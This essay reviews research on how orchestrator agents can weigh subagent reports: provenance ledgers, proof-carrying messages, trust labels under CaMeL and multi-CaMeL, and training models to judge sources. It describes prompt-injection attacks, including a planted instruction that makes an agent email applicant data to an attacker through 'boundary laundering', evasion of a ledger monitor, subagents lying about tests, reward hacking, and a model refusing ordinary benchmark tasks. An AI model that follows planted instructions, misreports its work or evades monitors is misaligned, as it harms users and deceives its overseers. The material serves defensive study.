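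Perhaps a capable model would notice that something was wrong. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked readers to say which copies someone had altered:

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most changes, but only by distrusting two in five clean records. All three models were much better at using a record than at checking it. They correctly named the programming fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but when they quoted passages in support, they overestimated the share that rested on anything beyond the agent's own words, by 18 points for Claude, 46 for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. An orchestrator that reads a subagent's provenance record may well make the same mistake and treat the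 subagent's own account as independent evidence.

Dai and colleagues propose keeping a second log that the harness cannot edit, which they call a ledger. Whatever a harness records, it has to send requests to a model and act on a computer. They placed a separate program at these two points to log every request and reply, every process that starts and every file that changes. Other software then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything in the ledger but missing from the record is an omission, and anything in the record with no match in the ledger is an invention or a change.

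In their cleanest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On an earlier set, it caught 109 of 115 alterations. The false-alarm rate there is harder to judge because the comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records with the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, and only one after they added more exceptions.

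The researchers also let a model that knew the rules try to slip 100 false entries past the comparison, in two rounds of 50. The original rules caught all 65 entries with new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record. The researchers repaired a stricter version after the first round, and it caught all 50 entries in the second, but it also flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness.

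The comparison has to be automatic. When Dai and colleagues just gave the model readers the ledger along with the record, the readers identified the fault about as often as they did without the ledger. A system built on this idea should therefore send the orchestrator a short notice of any mismatch, also so that it doesn't have to read both logs.

The ledger lacks the last tool output of each run because that output never goes back to the model. It records only the exit code, a number that indicates whether the process that produced the output succeeded or failed. Whoever operates the ledger could rewrite it, although the researchers showed that the model provider's own copies can expose this. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. The researchers tested programming tasks of at most seven minutes and did not study relays between subagents.

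In the library example, a ledger would contain the page text subagent A received and the summary it returned. Software could use these to prove that the word "may" was in the post but not in A's summary. It could not determine whether version 4.2 has a flaw, because the ledger records only what models read and wrote.

### Proofs attached to messages

A ledger helps an auditor review a past run, but an orchestrator has to decide how to weigh a report when it arrives. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, for sending the evidence with the report. The subagent makes its tool calls through a signer, a separate service that it cannot control. The signer holds the cryptographic keys and keeps a log that the subagent cannot write to. For calls that matter, another trusted program runs the tool and reports the result directly to the signer.

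When the subagent reports that a test passed, it attaches the relevant log entries and short mathematical proofs that they belong to the log. The receiver checks the signatures and proofs in about a millisecond without contacting anyone, and gives each claim one of three results:

- Proven: a party other than the subagent recorded an event that matches the claim.
- Unproven: there is no evidence, the evidence is only the subagent's own report, or the receiver cannot tell whether it matches.
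- Failed: the claim is malformed, its evidence does not check out, or the records do not show what it states.

Keeping "unproven" separate from "failed" prevents an honest subagent without a proof from looking like a liar, and the orchestrator can treat its claim as ordinary testimony. But a subagent's own report can never count as proof, no matter how often the subagent repeats it. Such a proof differs from an ordinary digital signature, which shows who sent a message but not whether it is true, since a subagent can sign a false message.

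Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs, including 712 lies of sixteen kinds. Some cited tests that had failed, some reused another agent's records, and others claimed broader approval than a person had given. The receiver rejected 626 lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted ten. Ghosh also modelled six existing agent protocols from their specifications, and each accepted between 504 and 712 of the same lies. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Ghosh chose the lies and most of those protocols are meant to establish who sent a message or who authorised a payment.

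All ten accepted lies relied on outdated evidence. For example, a set of tests passed, then someone changed the code and the tests failed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. The protocol therefore missed Ghosh's target of accepting no lies. It also missed the target of proving 99% of honest claims, since it proved only 76 of 78. In the two exceptions, an agent had reached a web server, but the server returned "not found" and the log recorded the call as unsuccessful. The protocol did meet the target for claims that rested only on the agent's own report, leaving all 72 unproven.

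A valid proof that a command succeeded doesn't show that the relevant tests ran, because some test programs report success when their settings select no tests. A receiver can reduce the risk of being misled by accepting only commands it recognizes and rejecting evidence older than a set limit. It must also trust the signer completely, since anyone who obtains the signer's key can forge records, messages and approvals.

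The protocol covers four kinds of claim: that a test command passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a web host, or that it wrote a particular file. "Version 4.2 has a flaw" is none of these. Subagent A could prove that it connected to the discussion site, but not what the post said or that A summarized it fairly. A subagent that tested the library would have a better case, but the protocol has no claim type for a failed test, so the subagent would have to write a test that passes when the flaw is present.

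Relays also limit the use of these proofs. The receiver accepts only records from the sender's own run, which stops one agent from passing off another's work as its own. As a result, subagent B cannot use A's records to prove what A did, and the orchestrator would need a message from A itself. The proofs are therefore most useful for actions that a subagent carried out and reports directly, where they can give the orchestrator a definite answer so that it need not discount the claim. They help little with a summary of something that a subagent read.

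### Tracing a claim through a paraphrase

Connecting a summary with its source requires judging whether one sentence supports another. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained Qwen3-8B to record this judgement as it writes. After each sentence of an answer, the model lists the source sentences behind it and labels how the sentence uses them. "Quotation" means that the sentence copies or closely follows the source, "compression" that it summarises the source, and "inference" that it draws a conclusion from the source.

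These labels would help an orchestrator. If subagent B marked "version 4.2 has a flaw" as an inference, the orchestrator would know that the words were B's own and could ask to see the post. But getting the labels and links right is difficult. Wei and colleagues counted a link as correct only if it had the right document, sentence and label. On a scale where 100 means finding every link and adding no false ones, GenProve scored 51.21 and GLM-4.5, the best of fourteen other models, scored 44.55. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

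Finding the right document is much easier. When Wei and colleagues ignored the sentence and the label, GenProve's score rose to 92.43. Across the models, quotations were easiest to trace, while compression and inference were much harder. This is a problem for relays, because subagents mostly compress. An orchestrator can probably rely on such a record to find the right document, but should be more careful about which sentence in it supports the claim.

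In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model of similar size to use tools to answer questions about images. The model links each sentence of its answer to a tool result, using the same three labels. In training, it received a reward only if the answer was right and every link passed a check, with a bonus for using a larger share of its tool results. Its answers were right 78.23% of the time, compared with 70.94% for the same base model trained to use tools without recording links. It also made fewer tool calls, 3,486 instead of 4,949, so tracking evidence seems to have helped it search as well.

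TRACER's links scored 90.52, far above GenProve's. Part of the difference may come from the task, since TRACER's training answers averaged only 2.4 sentences and drew on a handful of tool results. A language model, which can make mistakes, also did some of the checking. Yu and colleagues accept that a valid link does not prove that the answering model used the evidence to reach its answer. This is a minor problem for an orchestrator, which needs to know whether the post supports the claim but doesn't need to know how subagent A arrived at it.

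Link errors accumulate with each hop. If each subagent linked its sentence to the right sentence in the previous summary 80% of the time, a trace back through two hops would be right only 64% of the time. It would be better for software to give the post an identifier when subagent A opens the page and store the post's exact words outside the models, much as Anthropic recommends passing references to files. Subagent B would attach the identifier to its line, and the orchestrator could retrieve the original sentence whenever the claim mattered. This would also keep the full records out of the orchestrator's context until it needed them.

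No model would then have to copy the user's words correctly, but subagents would still choose which identifiers to attach. If a maintainer had replied that nobody could reproduce the problem, and subagent A passed on only the identifier of the original post, the orchestrator would receive a genuine quotation with an accurate source but no sign of the reply.

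## Third view: untrusted content stays untrusted

If an attacker wrote the post about version 4.2, a complete provenance record would still show a real page, a real user name and an exact quotation. The orchestrator would have to judge the post's honesty mainly from text the attacker had chosen. On the third view, software outside the model should therefore track where data came from and limit which actions untrusted data can trigger, regardless of how strongly the orchestrator believes that data.

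If a discounted report still carries any weight, an attacker can exploit that by posting more reports. Suppose the orchestrator gives the flaw a 1% chance and will downgrade the library once it is 90% sure. After three hops, each report has a likelihood ratio of 3.8, so six posts that look independent are enough. If the developer cuts the ratio to 1.2 for any page that strangers can edit, the attacker needs 38 posts, which a language model can write in minutes. The developer could instead cap the combined weight of all such pages so that no number of them could bring the orchestrator to 90%, but that cap would itself be a fixed rule about untrusted content.

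### The label rule

The central rule is that an output is no more trusted than its least trusted input. The rule comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security much older than language models. The simplest version has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and software gives each new piece of data the lowest label of any of its inputs.

In the library example, the user's request is trusted and the discussion page is untrusted, because anyone can write there. Subagent A's summary draws on the page, so it is untrusted too. Suppose subagent B combines that summary with the official release notes of four other libraries, which the developer has decided to trust. B's overview is still untrusted because one of its five inputs is untrusted. The orchestrator may mention the flaw in its answer, but the software blocks any project change that depends on B's overview.

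Sending the overview through ten more trusted models would not change its label, because the label records origin, not accuracy. By contrast, under the flip formula from the first view, ten more hops with a 5% error rate per hop would leave only 35% of the report's margin over chance. Trusted models can't raise the label, since the overview is all they have to work from. Agreement can't raise it either, so 38 planted posts can't change the project any more than one can.

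### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

When a language model reads a user's request and a web page together, either can affect every word it writes afterwards. Software outside the model can't tell which one did, so it has to treat all of the model's later output as untrusted. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids this by never showing untrusted text to the model that makes the plan. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison from 2023. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

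1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short Python program that fixes which tools the agent will call, in what order and under what conditions.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, stores whatever a tool returns in a variable. The planning model doesn't see the contents.
3. If the task requires reading those contents, the program hands them to a second, quarantined model. This model can summarise a page or extract a date from it, but it has no access to tools that could do harm.
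4. The interpreter records where each value came from and which other values went into it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the developer's security policies. One policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone without the right to read it.

Suppose the user only wants to know whether the libraries are safe. The program fetches the discussion page, has the quarantined model check whether anyone there has reported a flaw, and puts the answer in a report. An instruction in a post to install version 4.1 has no effect, because the program contains no installation step and the planning model never reads the post. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow paths set in advance by trusted information.

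If the user had asked the agent to replace any library with a known flaw, the program would contain a branch such as "if the page reports a flaw, install the previous version". The attacker could then trigger that branch without a hidden instruction, just by falsely claiming that version 4.2 has a flaw. Control-flow integrity allows this because the branch was already in the plan. To prevent it, the developer has to add a policy that blocks installation when the decision depends on untrusted data.

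Even then, the interpreter may fail to track the connection. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a weakness that Garby, Gordon and Sands found in CaMeL, and accept that their own system inherits it. For example, a program might start with version 4.1 as its choice and switch to 4.2 only if the page reports no flaw. If the page reports a flaw, the choice remains 4.1, and the interpreter can still label it trusted even though the page determined it.

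### Boundary laundering

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether a group of agents is secure when each runs CaMeL separately. Their orchestrator had one subagent that could query a database of job applicants and another that could send emails and chat messages. The user asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of the applicants by chat. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

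The database agent and the orchestrator both kept the text in variables, so their planning models never received the planted instruction and their plans didn't change. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into a written request to the messaging agent. Because a subagent in this design treats its parent as its user, the messaging agent's planning model received the instruction as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Every agent followed the rules for its own inputs, but the text lost its untrusted label when it passed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

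They also prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents is vulnerable to this problem if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can use one tool's result in a call to the next. An agent that has read such data may pass it to a subagent in an instruction. If the agent has no subagents, its parent may call it again with an instruction based on its first answer.

The multi-CaMeL extension divides each call to a subagent into two channels. The first contains the written instruction, which the subagent's planning model reads. The second contains variables, which the subagent's program can use but its planning model can't see. The interpreter stops any call whose written instruction depends on a tool's output. Each variable keeps its record of origin when it moves to the next agent.

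In the library example, the orchestrator could no longer paste A's summary into its request to B. It would ask B to condense "the attached summaries" and send the text as a variable. If an order in the attacker's post survived A's summary, B would treat it as text to condense. The claim about version 4.2 would also reach B, still labeled untrusted.

Multi-CaMeL requires a strict tree, in which each subagent has one parent and agents communicate only through calls and replies. Claude Code's nested subagents roughly fit this pattern, but some of Anthropic's other recommendations make it harder to keep the labels. If subagents save reports to shared files, the labels have to follow the files. If an orchestrator resumes an old subagent with its full history, the history may contain untrusted text from the earlier job. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared storage to future work and advise against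 carrying such history into a later call.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a test called MultiAgentDojo from an existing benchmark for prompt injection. They divided the tools for office work, banking, chat and travel among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. The test has 97 ordinary tasks without an attack and 949 cases with a planted instruction. They compared agents with no CaMeL, agents that each ran CaMeL separately, and multi-CaMeL:

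| Model | Attacks succeeded: no CaMeL | Attacks succeeded: separate CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Tasks completed: separate CaMeL | Tasks completed: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
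| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any of the models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% (nine of 4,745) succeeded with separate CaMeL. All nine used boundary laundering.

Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the average attack success rate without protection. For the two strongest models, multi-CaMeL prevented few or no attacks and lowered task completion by 17 and 21 percentage points. This comparison is slightly unfair to multi-CaMeL for two reasons. First, GPT-5.5 may have resisted every attack only because the attacks were too weak, since participants in a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model tested. Second, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because it recognised a security test. On the other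 45, its success rate with multi-CaMeL fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

The second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, contains maintenance tasks for industrial equipment. Peters-Gill and colleagues excluded 29 tasks that lacked the necessary data and used the remaining 112. Averaged over the five models, separate CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. At least on these tasks, a developer who already uses CaMeL therefore loses little by also protecting the boundaries between agents, but one who starts with no protection loses much more. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss as modest for the strongest models, but GPT-5.5 lost 8 points and Claude Fable 5 lost about 20. Such losses may be worth accepting for agents that can move money, but they seem too large for agents that only read and summarise.

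Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before it saw any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can only take paths already in its program. This would seriously handicap a system like Anthropic's Research feature, where the lead agent reads the first findings and then decides what to search for next.

The experiments don't show the drawbacks of the label rule itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues didn't turn on any security policies, so labels never blocked an action just because its data came from an untrusted source. The labels only kept such data out of written instructions.

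### Approvals that arrive through another agent

Suppose B also reports that the user has approved a return to version 4.1. B wrote this after reading untrusted text, so under the label rule the statement can't authorise anything. The software would have to find the approval in the user's own messages, or in a signed record of the kind Ghosh proposes.

The rules that AI companies write for their models also support this view. Instructions in a subagent's report have no authority under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, and by the same reasoning a relayed approval is at most evidence that the user approved something. Under the constitution, Claude would also be right to give an unverified message in the user's turn no more trust than it gives the user, even if the message claims to come from Anthropic or the business running the service.

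As an exception, Claude can be less wary of an unverified message that asks for safer behaviour, since Claude would usually be willing to do that at the user's request anyway. This exception would need care with relayed claims, because a harmful request can sound cautious. For example, an attacker who can break into version 4.1 would have reason to warn that version 4.2 has a security flaw and should be abandoned.

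Claude subagents should, however, normally follow instructions passed down by a Claude orchestrator, because the constitution makes it their operator or user. Boundary laundering exploits this arrangement. If the orchestrator marks text from a web page as a quotation, a subagent can apply the rule for shared documents and ignore any orders in it. But if the orchestrator works the page's words into its own sentence, the subagent can't tell which words came from the page. The constitution does assign the roles of operator and user between agents, so *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a forum post, goes too far in saying that the document doesn't really consider communication between agents. Still, Anthropic itself expects to provide more detailed guidance for multi-agent systems.

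OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on October 29, 2026. Its core is a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this gives each instruction an authority level to resolve conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. Under the first Spec, from 2024, models should treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information, unless unquoted text explicitly overrides this rule. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* quotes both the rule and the exception. When a subagent's report reaches the orchestrator as a tool output, the rule covers any instruction in it.

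That rule probably still applies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with the previous one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. He also noted a new rule that a model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. An orchestrator that is not allowed to alter the project therefore must not have a subagent alter it.

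Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which is a weaker safeguard than software that blocks a call. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution.

### Labels that spread

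The label rule can only lower trust, so untrusted labels accumulate as a task goes on. If one in ten items is untrusted, an answer that draws on twenty randomly chosen items has a 12% chance of being trusted. A long web research task would soon have almost nothing trusted left. The label would then be of little use to the orchestrator, because a stranger's guess would get the same label as a careful report by a security firm whose website the developer hasn't approved.

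Tracking each value separately slows the spread of the untrusted label. If the orchestrator keeps its findings about twenty libraries in twenty variables, the post about version 4.2 makes only one variable untrusted. Tracking no longer helps once a model reads all twenty together and writes a recommendation, because the software has to assume that every variable influenced the text.

Developers can also preserve much of the orchestrator's usefulness by reserving the strictest rules for the riskiest actions. The orchestrator might be allowed to open another public page or write a draft based on untrusted data, but not to install software or send money. The developer must then decide in advance which actions are harmless. Even opening a web page can be harmful, because the address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

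### Protected plans and false answers

A user who reads "version 4.2 has a flaw" in the orchestrator's report may downgrade the library by hand. In that case, the attacker gets the result they wanted even though the plan was secure and the agent took no forbidden action. The report should therefore show the label to the user as well. Otherwise, the last handoff, from the orchestrator to a person, will also hide that the claim came from an untrusted source.

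Answers can also be wrong without an attacker. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a subagent could not find data for the machine or dates in the request and returned data for a similar machine or period. The orchestrator had written its program before it saw the reply, so it used the data as if they were correct. An orchestrator that could read the reply might have noticed the mismatch.

Even invented content can be labeled trusted. In one MultiAgentDojo run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the user asked the agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The planning model wrote the feedback into its program before the agent had fetched either site, praising one for its "clean design" and the other for its engaging posts. Each site in fact contained a line or two of text and a planted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues present this run as one where multi-CaMeL stopped the attack and completed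 the task. The praise came only from the planning model, which had seen only trusted inputs, so the label rule counted it as trusted.

Garby, Gordon and Sands define a stricter standard, under which untrusted inputs can't affect what an agent does or reports, except by stopping it from finishing. This would rule out branch steering, but an orchestrator asked about version 4.2 would also have to give the same answer whatever the discussion page contained. An orchestrator that is supposed to learn from the web has to let untrusted claims change its answers, so it still needs a way to decide how much to believe them.

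### Checks that restore trust

Defenders of the label rule can reply that a check may restore trust to one item. Suppose the post prompts the orchestrator to check version 4.2 with a test the developer had already written. The post had no influence on how the test works or on whether the library passes, so the software can label the test result trusted while the post and its summaries stay untrusted.

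This works only if the attacker can't influence the check. A test copied from the discussion page would be useless, since the attacker could write one that always fails. Asking another model whether the post seems genuine has the same weakness, because that model would be reading the attacker's words. The result should also be narrow, such as "passed" or "failed". If the test finds a flaw, the orchestrator learns that version 4.2 is faulty, but it has no better reason than before to follow the post's advice and return to version 4.1.

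The attacker still influences which tests the orchestrator runs. With the 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, false posts about twenty sound libraries would give a 64% chance that at least one library fails its test. An orchestrator that downgraded after any failed test would probably make a needless change. To avoid this, the orchestrator should leave the posts out of its calculation and start from its original 1% estimate for each library. A failed test, with its likelihood ratio of 16, then raises the probability of a flaw to only 14%. A second independent failure raises it to 72%, and a third to 98%.

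## Fourth view: train the orchestrator to judge its sources

The label rule can stop an orchestrator from changing a project because of the post about version 4.2, but it gives no estimate of how likely the flaw is. The fourth view is that developers should train the orchestrator to make that estimate.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and the training software adjusts it to make the better-rewarded attempts more likely. This avoids having to estimate an error rate for every hop. The orchestrator could also learn to use signs that are hard to put into a formula, such as a subagent's tendency to sound more confident when it has read less. The risk is that the orchestrator learns to earn the reward without learning good judgement.

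### What a reward for right answers teaches

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model to use its peers' track records. A small model had to answer a mathematics or programming question, and could read two peers' answers to it and to five earlier questions. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The reward depended only on the model's final answer.

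When Qwen 2.5-3B could read the peers' reasoning, training raised its score on the mathematics questions from 56.7% to 86.5%, but the model was mostly judging the peers' answers rather than their track records. The researchers showed this by swapping the peers at test time, so that the one with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other gave the right one. A model that relied on track records should have adopted the wrong answer, but accuracy fell only to 81.1%.

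That isn't always a mistake, because reasoning that a model can follow is better evidence than a reputation. But the model also did badly when both peers were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 48.7% when it saw the peers' reasoning, and from 73.0% to 5.4% when it saw only their answers. The same model trained to work alone scored 64.9%, higher than either result with wrong peers. In training, one of the two peers had always been right, so the model was never rewarded for rejecting both. An orchestrator could learn the same habit if its training tasks always included one good report.

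The mathematics percentages all fit a test of 37 questions, so the drop from 86.5% to 81.1% may come from just two questions. The drop to 5.4% is far too large to be due to chance.

### Profiling the peers first

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task into two steps:

1. The model reads only the earlier rounds and writes a profile of its peers. It can't see the current question or anyone's answer to it.
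2. The software removes the earlier rounds and gives the model its own profile, the current question and the peers' current answers. The model then answers.

In the full version, the model must also end the first step by naming the most trustworthy peer, and it earns a separate reward if it is right. The second step earns a reward for a correct final answer. The results for Qwen 2.5-3B with two peers show why the split matters:

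| Training | Mathematics, answers only | Mathematics, with reasoning | Programming, answers only | Programming, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, reward for the answer | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| One step, both rewards | 62.2% | 75.7% | 55.4% | 82.4% |
| Two steps, reward for the answer | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two steps, both rewards | 81.1% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 100.0% |

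Adding the second reward to one-step training made the model worse in all four cases. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the developer wanted. The reliable peer was always the one with the right current answer, so the model could guess which answer looked best and name the peer that gave it. In the two-step version, the model must name a peer before it sees any current answers. An orchestrator that rated its subagents while reading an alarming report about version 4.2 could make a similar mistake and credit the subagent for sounding convincing.

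### Four peers and small tests

For the main evaluation, Zhou and colleagues used four peers and two harder sets of questions: MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA, which covers advanced science. In one setting, the peers were four ordinary models of very different strength. In the other, all four were copies of one strong model. One copy argued for the correct answer, while the other three inserted small errors that led to wrong ones. The table gives the results for the two models that the researchers trained, when they could see only the peers' final answers:

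| Model and test | Working alone | Ordinary peers, no history | Ordinary peers, profiles | Deceptive peers, no history | Deceptive peers, profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 70.0% | 67.8% | 71.1% | 70.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen 3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 71.1% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 71.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 3-4B, GPQA | 55.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B, GPQA | 52.5% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |

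Profiles helped in all eight comparisons, so the direction of the effect is believable. Its size is uncertain because the tests were small, with 90 questions for MMLU-Pro and 40 for GPQA. On GPQA, the improvement from 45% to 50% is two more correct answers, and a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from training. With ordinary peers on MMLU-Pro, the untrained Qwen 3-4B scored 82.2% when the researchers prompted it to work in two steps, and 71.1% after training. Training did help Qwen 3-8B against deceptive peers, raising its score from 70.0% to 83.3%. Zhou and colleagues only prompted the larger models, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on GPQA with deceptive peers still rose from 90% to 100% with the two steps. Developers of a capable orchestrator could therefore try prompting alone first, asking it to write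 an assessment of each subagent before it opens their reports.

The profiles are also limited because the history contains the old questions and the peers' answers but not the correct answers, so the model has to grade its peers itself. On MMLU-Pro, the trained Qwen 3-4B identified the reliable peer 96.7% of the time. On GPQA, it did so 52.5% of the time and Qwen 3-8B 40%, where guessing would give 25%. A model can't build a good record of its sources in a subject where it can't judge their answers, which is where it most needs one. A real orchestrator could often do better if the software added known outcomes to the record, like those the controller uses in the first view.

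The task is simpler than an orchestrator's in two other ways. There is always one reliable peer to find, so the model doesn't have to learn how far to trust several mediocre ones. The peers also report directly to the model, without relays.

### Sources that change after earning trust

A model that uses track records well loses more accuracy when a reliable source starts giving wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap with the two-step method, again making the peer with the best record give a wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 96.7% to 46.7%, well below the 85.6% it scored with no peers. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 92.2% to 52.2%, but GPT-5-mini fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%. They take the large drops as proof that the models use their profiles, which is fair. They also warn that a model may rely too much on a peer that later fails or comes under an attacker's control.

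Subagents' reliability can change for ordinary reasons, such as a new model version or a website that changes hands. An attacker can also plan the change, by supplying accurate claims about minor libraries for months before lying about version 4.2.

Replacing the record with a short profile may make this harder to handle. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested language models that had reached a belief in different ways, comparing how far each moved after the same sixteen new observations. The models kept the answer but not the amount of evidence behind it, which they recovered each time by rereading the text. If the profile contains only "subagent A is the most trustworthy", the orchestrator has no text from which to recover the amount of evidence behind that judgment.

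The amount of evidence behind a reliability estimate affects how far it falls when A starts making mistakes. Suppose the orchestrator estimates reliability from A's right and wrong reports, starting from one imaginary report of each kind. If A has been right 9 times out of 10, five wrong reports in a row lower the estimate from 83% to 59%. If A has been right 90 times out of 100, the same five mistakes lower it only from 89% to 85%. The profile should therefore include the counts of right and wrong reports, preferably separated by type of task.

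A long record can also make the orchestrator too slow to react. After 100 correct reports and five wrong ones, the same method still gives A 94%. One remedy is to let old evidence fade, for example by multiplying all earlier counts by 0.9 whenever a new report arrives. A long run of correct reports then counts as at most ten, and five mistakes bring A down to about 58%. But with this change, even a source that never errs can't score above 92%.

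Fading doesn't protect against the first lie. The orchestrator will give that lie all the trust A has earned, and one lie may be enough for an attacker. For a high-stakes action, such as downgrading a library that other programs depend on, the orchestrator should decide whether to check the claim based mainly on how much harm a mistake would do, even if A's record is perfect.

### Knowing when a check is worth it

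Some models already make such decisions well without special training. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) describes 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, check or take over. The prompt gives the costs and the rules for how each partner behaves. In one scenario, for example, a software change after the first job affects the partner's work in only one area. With this information, the researchers could calculate the best choice at every point.

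Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, making the optimal choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62.3% and Qwen3.8 27B in 56.5%.

The weaker models often ran tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios where no test was worth running, Sonnet 5 ran one 29 times. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests in these scenarios could not have improved a later decision. But Sonnet 5 also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first move was slightly worse in the short term but revealed more about a partner, and Sonnet 5 chose it only once. In one of these, relying on a single adviser would have shown whether that adviser was right, while hedging between two showed only that at least one of them was.

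Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities for their partners' states in 24 scenarios. This corrected six of Claude Haiku 4.5's eight mistakes but led it to make five new ones. So an orchestrator that has learned how far to believe each subagent may still need separate training in how to act on those judgments. Real orchestrators also have a harder task than the models in the benchmark, because their prompts don't include a new subagent's error rate or when its reliability will change.

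### Judging by the label

An orchestrator trained with information about its sources may learn to rely on that information and neglect the evidence. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested for this in models that decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Each piece of evidence came with a label such as "high trust" or "low trust". The model gave a verdict, a confidence level and a decision on whether to search further.

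The researchers then swapped the high-trust and low-trust labels without changing the evidence or source names. They wanted the labels to affect confidence and search requests, but not the verdict. Confidence and search requests each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but the verdict often changed too. In one example, two figures from a US government website supported a claim about deportations. A trained model accepted the claim with 95% confidence when the website had a high-trust label, but answered "not enough information" when it had a low-trust label.

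Reinforcement learning made such changes more common in the larger of the two Qwen3 models, although the reward never mentioned trust. The table gives the results for that model, Qwen3-8B, on the main test, counting only cases where it was at least 70% confident before or after the exchange:

| Training | Verdict changed | Between "supports" and "refutes" | To or from "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|
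| None | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| With exchanged labels | 14.7% | 3.0% | 11.7% |

In the training data, the correct verdict was "refutes" for every claim with a low-trust source in its evidence, so a model could learn to go by the trust label and skip the text. This is a good reason to keep trust labels and verdicts independent in training data, but Su and colleagues didn't test whether the link caused the increase. The results fit that explanation only partly. Untrained models also changed their verdicts, and Qwen3-8B switched between "supports" and "refutes" less often after training, though a model that had learned "low trust means refuted" should have done so more often.

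Whether the increase matters also depends on what the label should do. If a developer tells the orchestrator that the source of the line about version 4.2 is unreliable, "not enough information" may be the right answer, since the line has little else to support it. Su and colleagues accept this as a reasonable alternative standard, and by that standard ordinary training reduced clear errors from 4.2% to 2.6%.

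To remedy this, they included each labelled training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with high and low swapped, and kept the correct verdict the same. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, this lowered the rate of changed verdicts by 7% to 35% in four of six settings without reducing accuracy. On the main test, the rate fell from 8.9% to 7.8%. The improvement carried over to a test in which the researchers removed all the labels, so the model had learned more than to ignore that swap. But outright reversals were as common as before, and Qwen3-8B showed no detectable benefit. The larger model was trained for the same number of steps at a quarter of the learning rate, which may explain the lack of benefit, but nobody has tested this.

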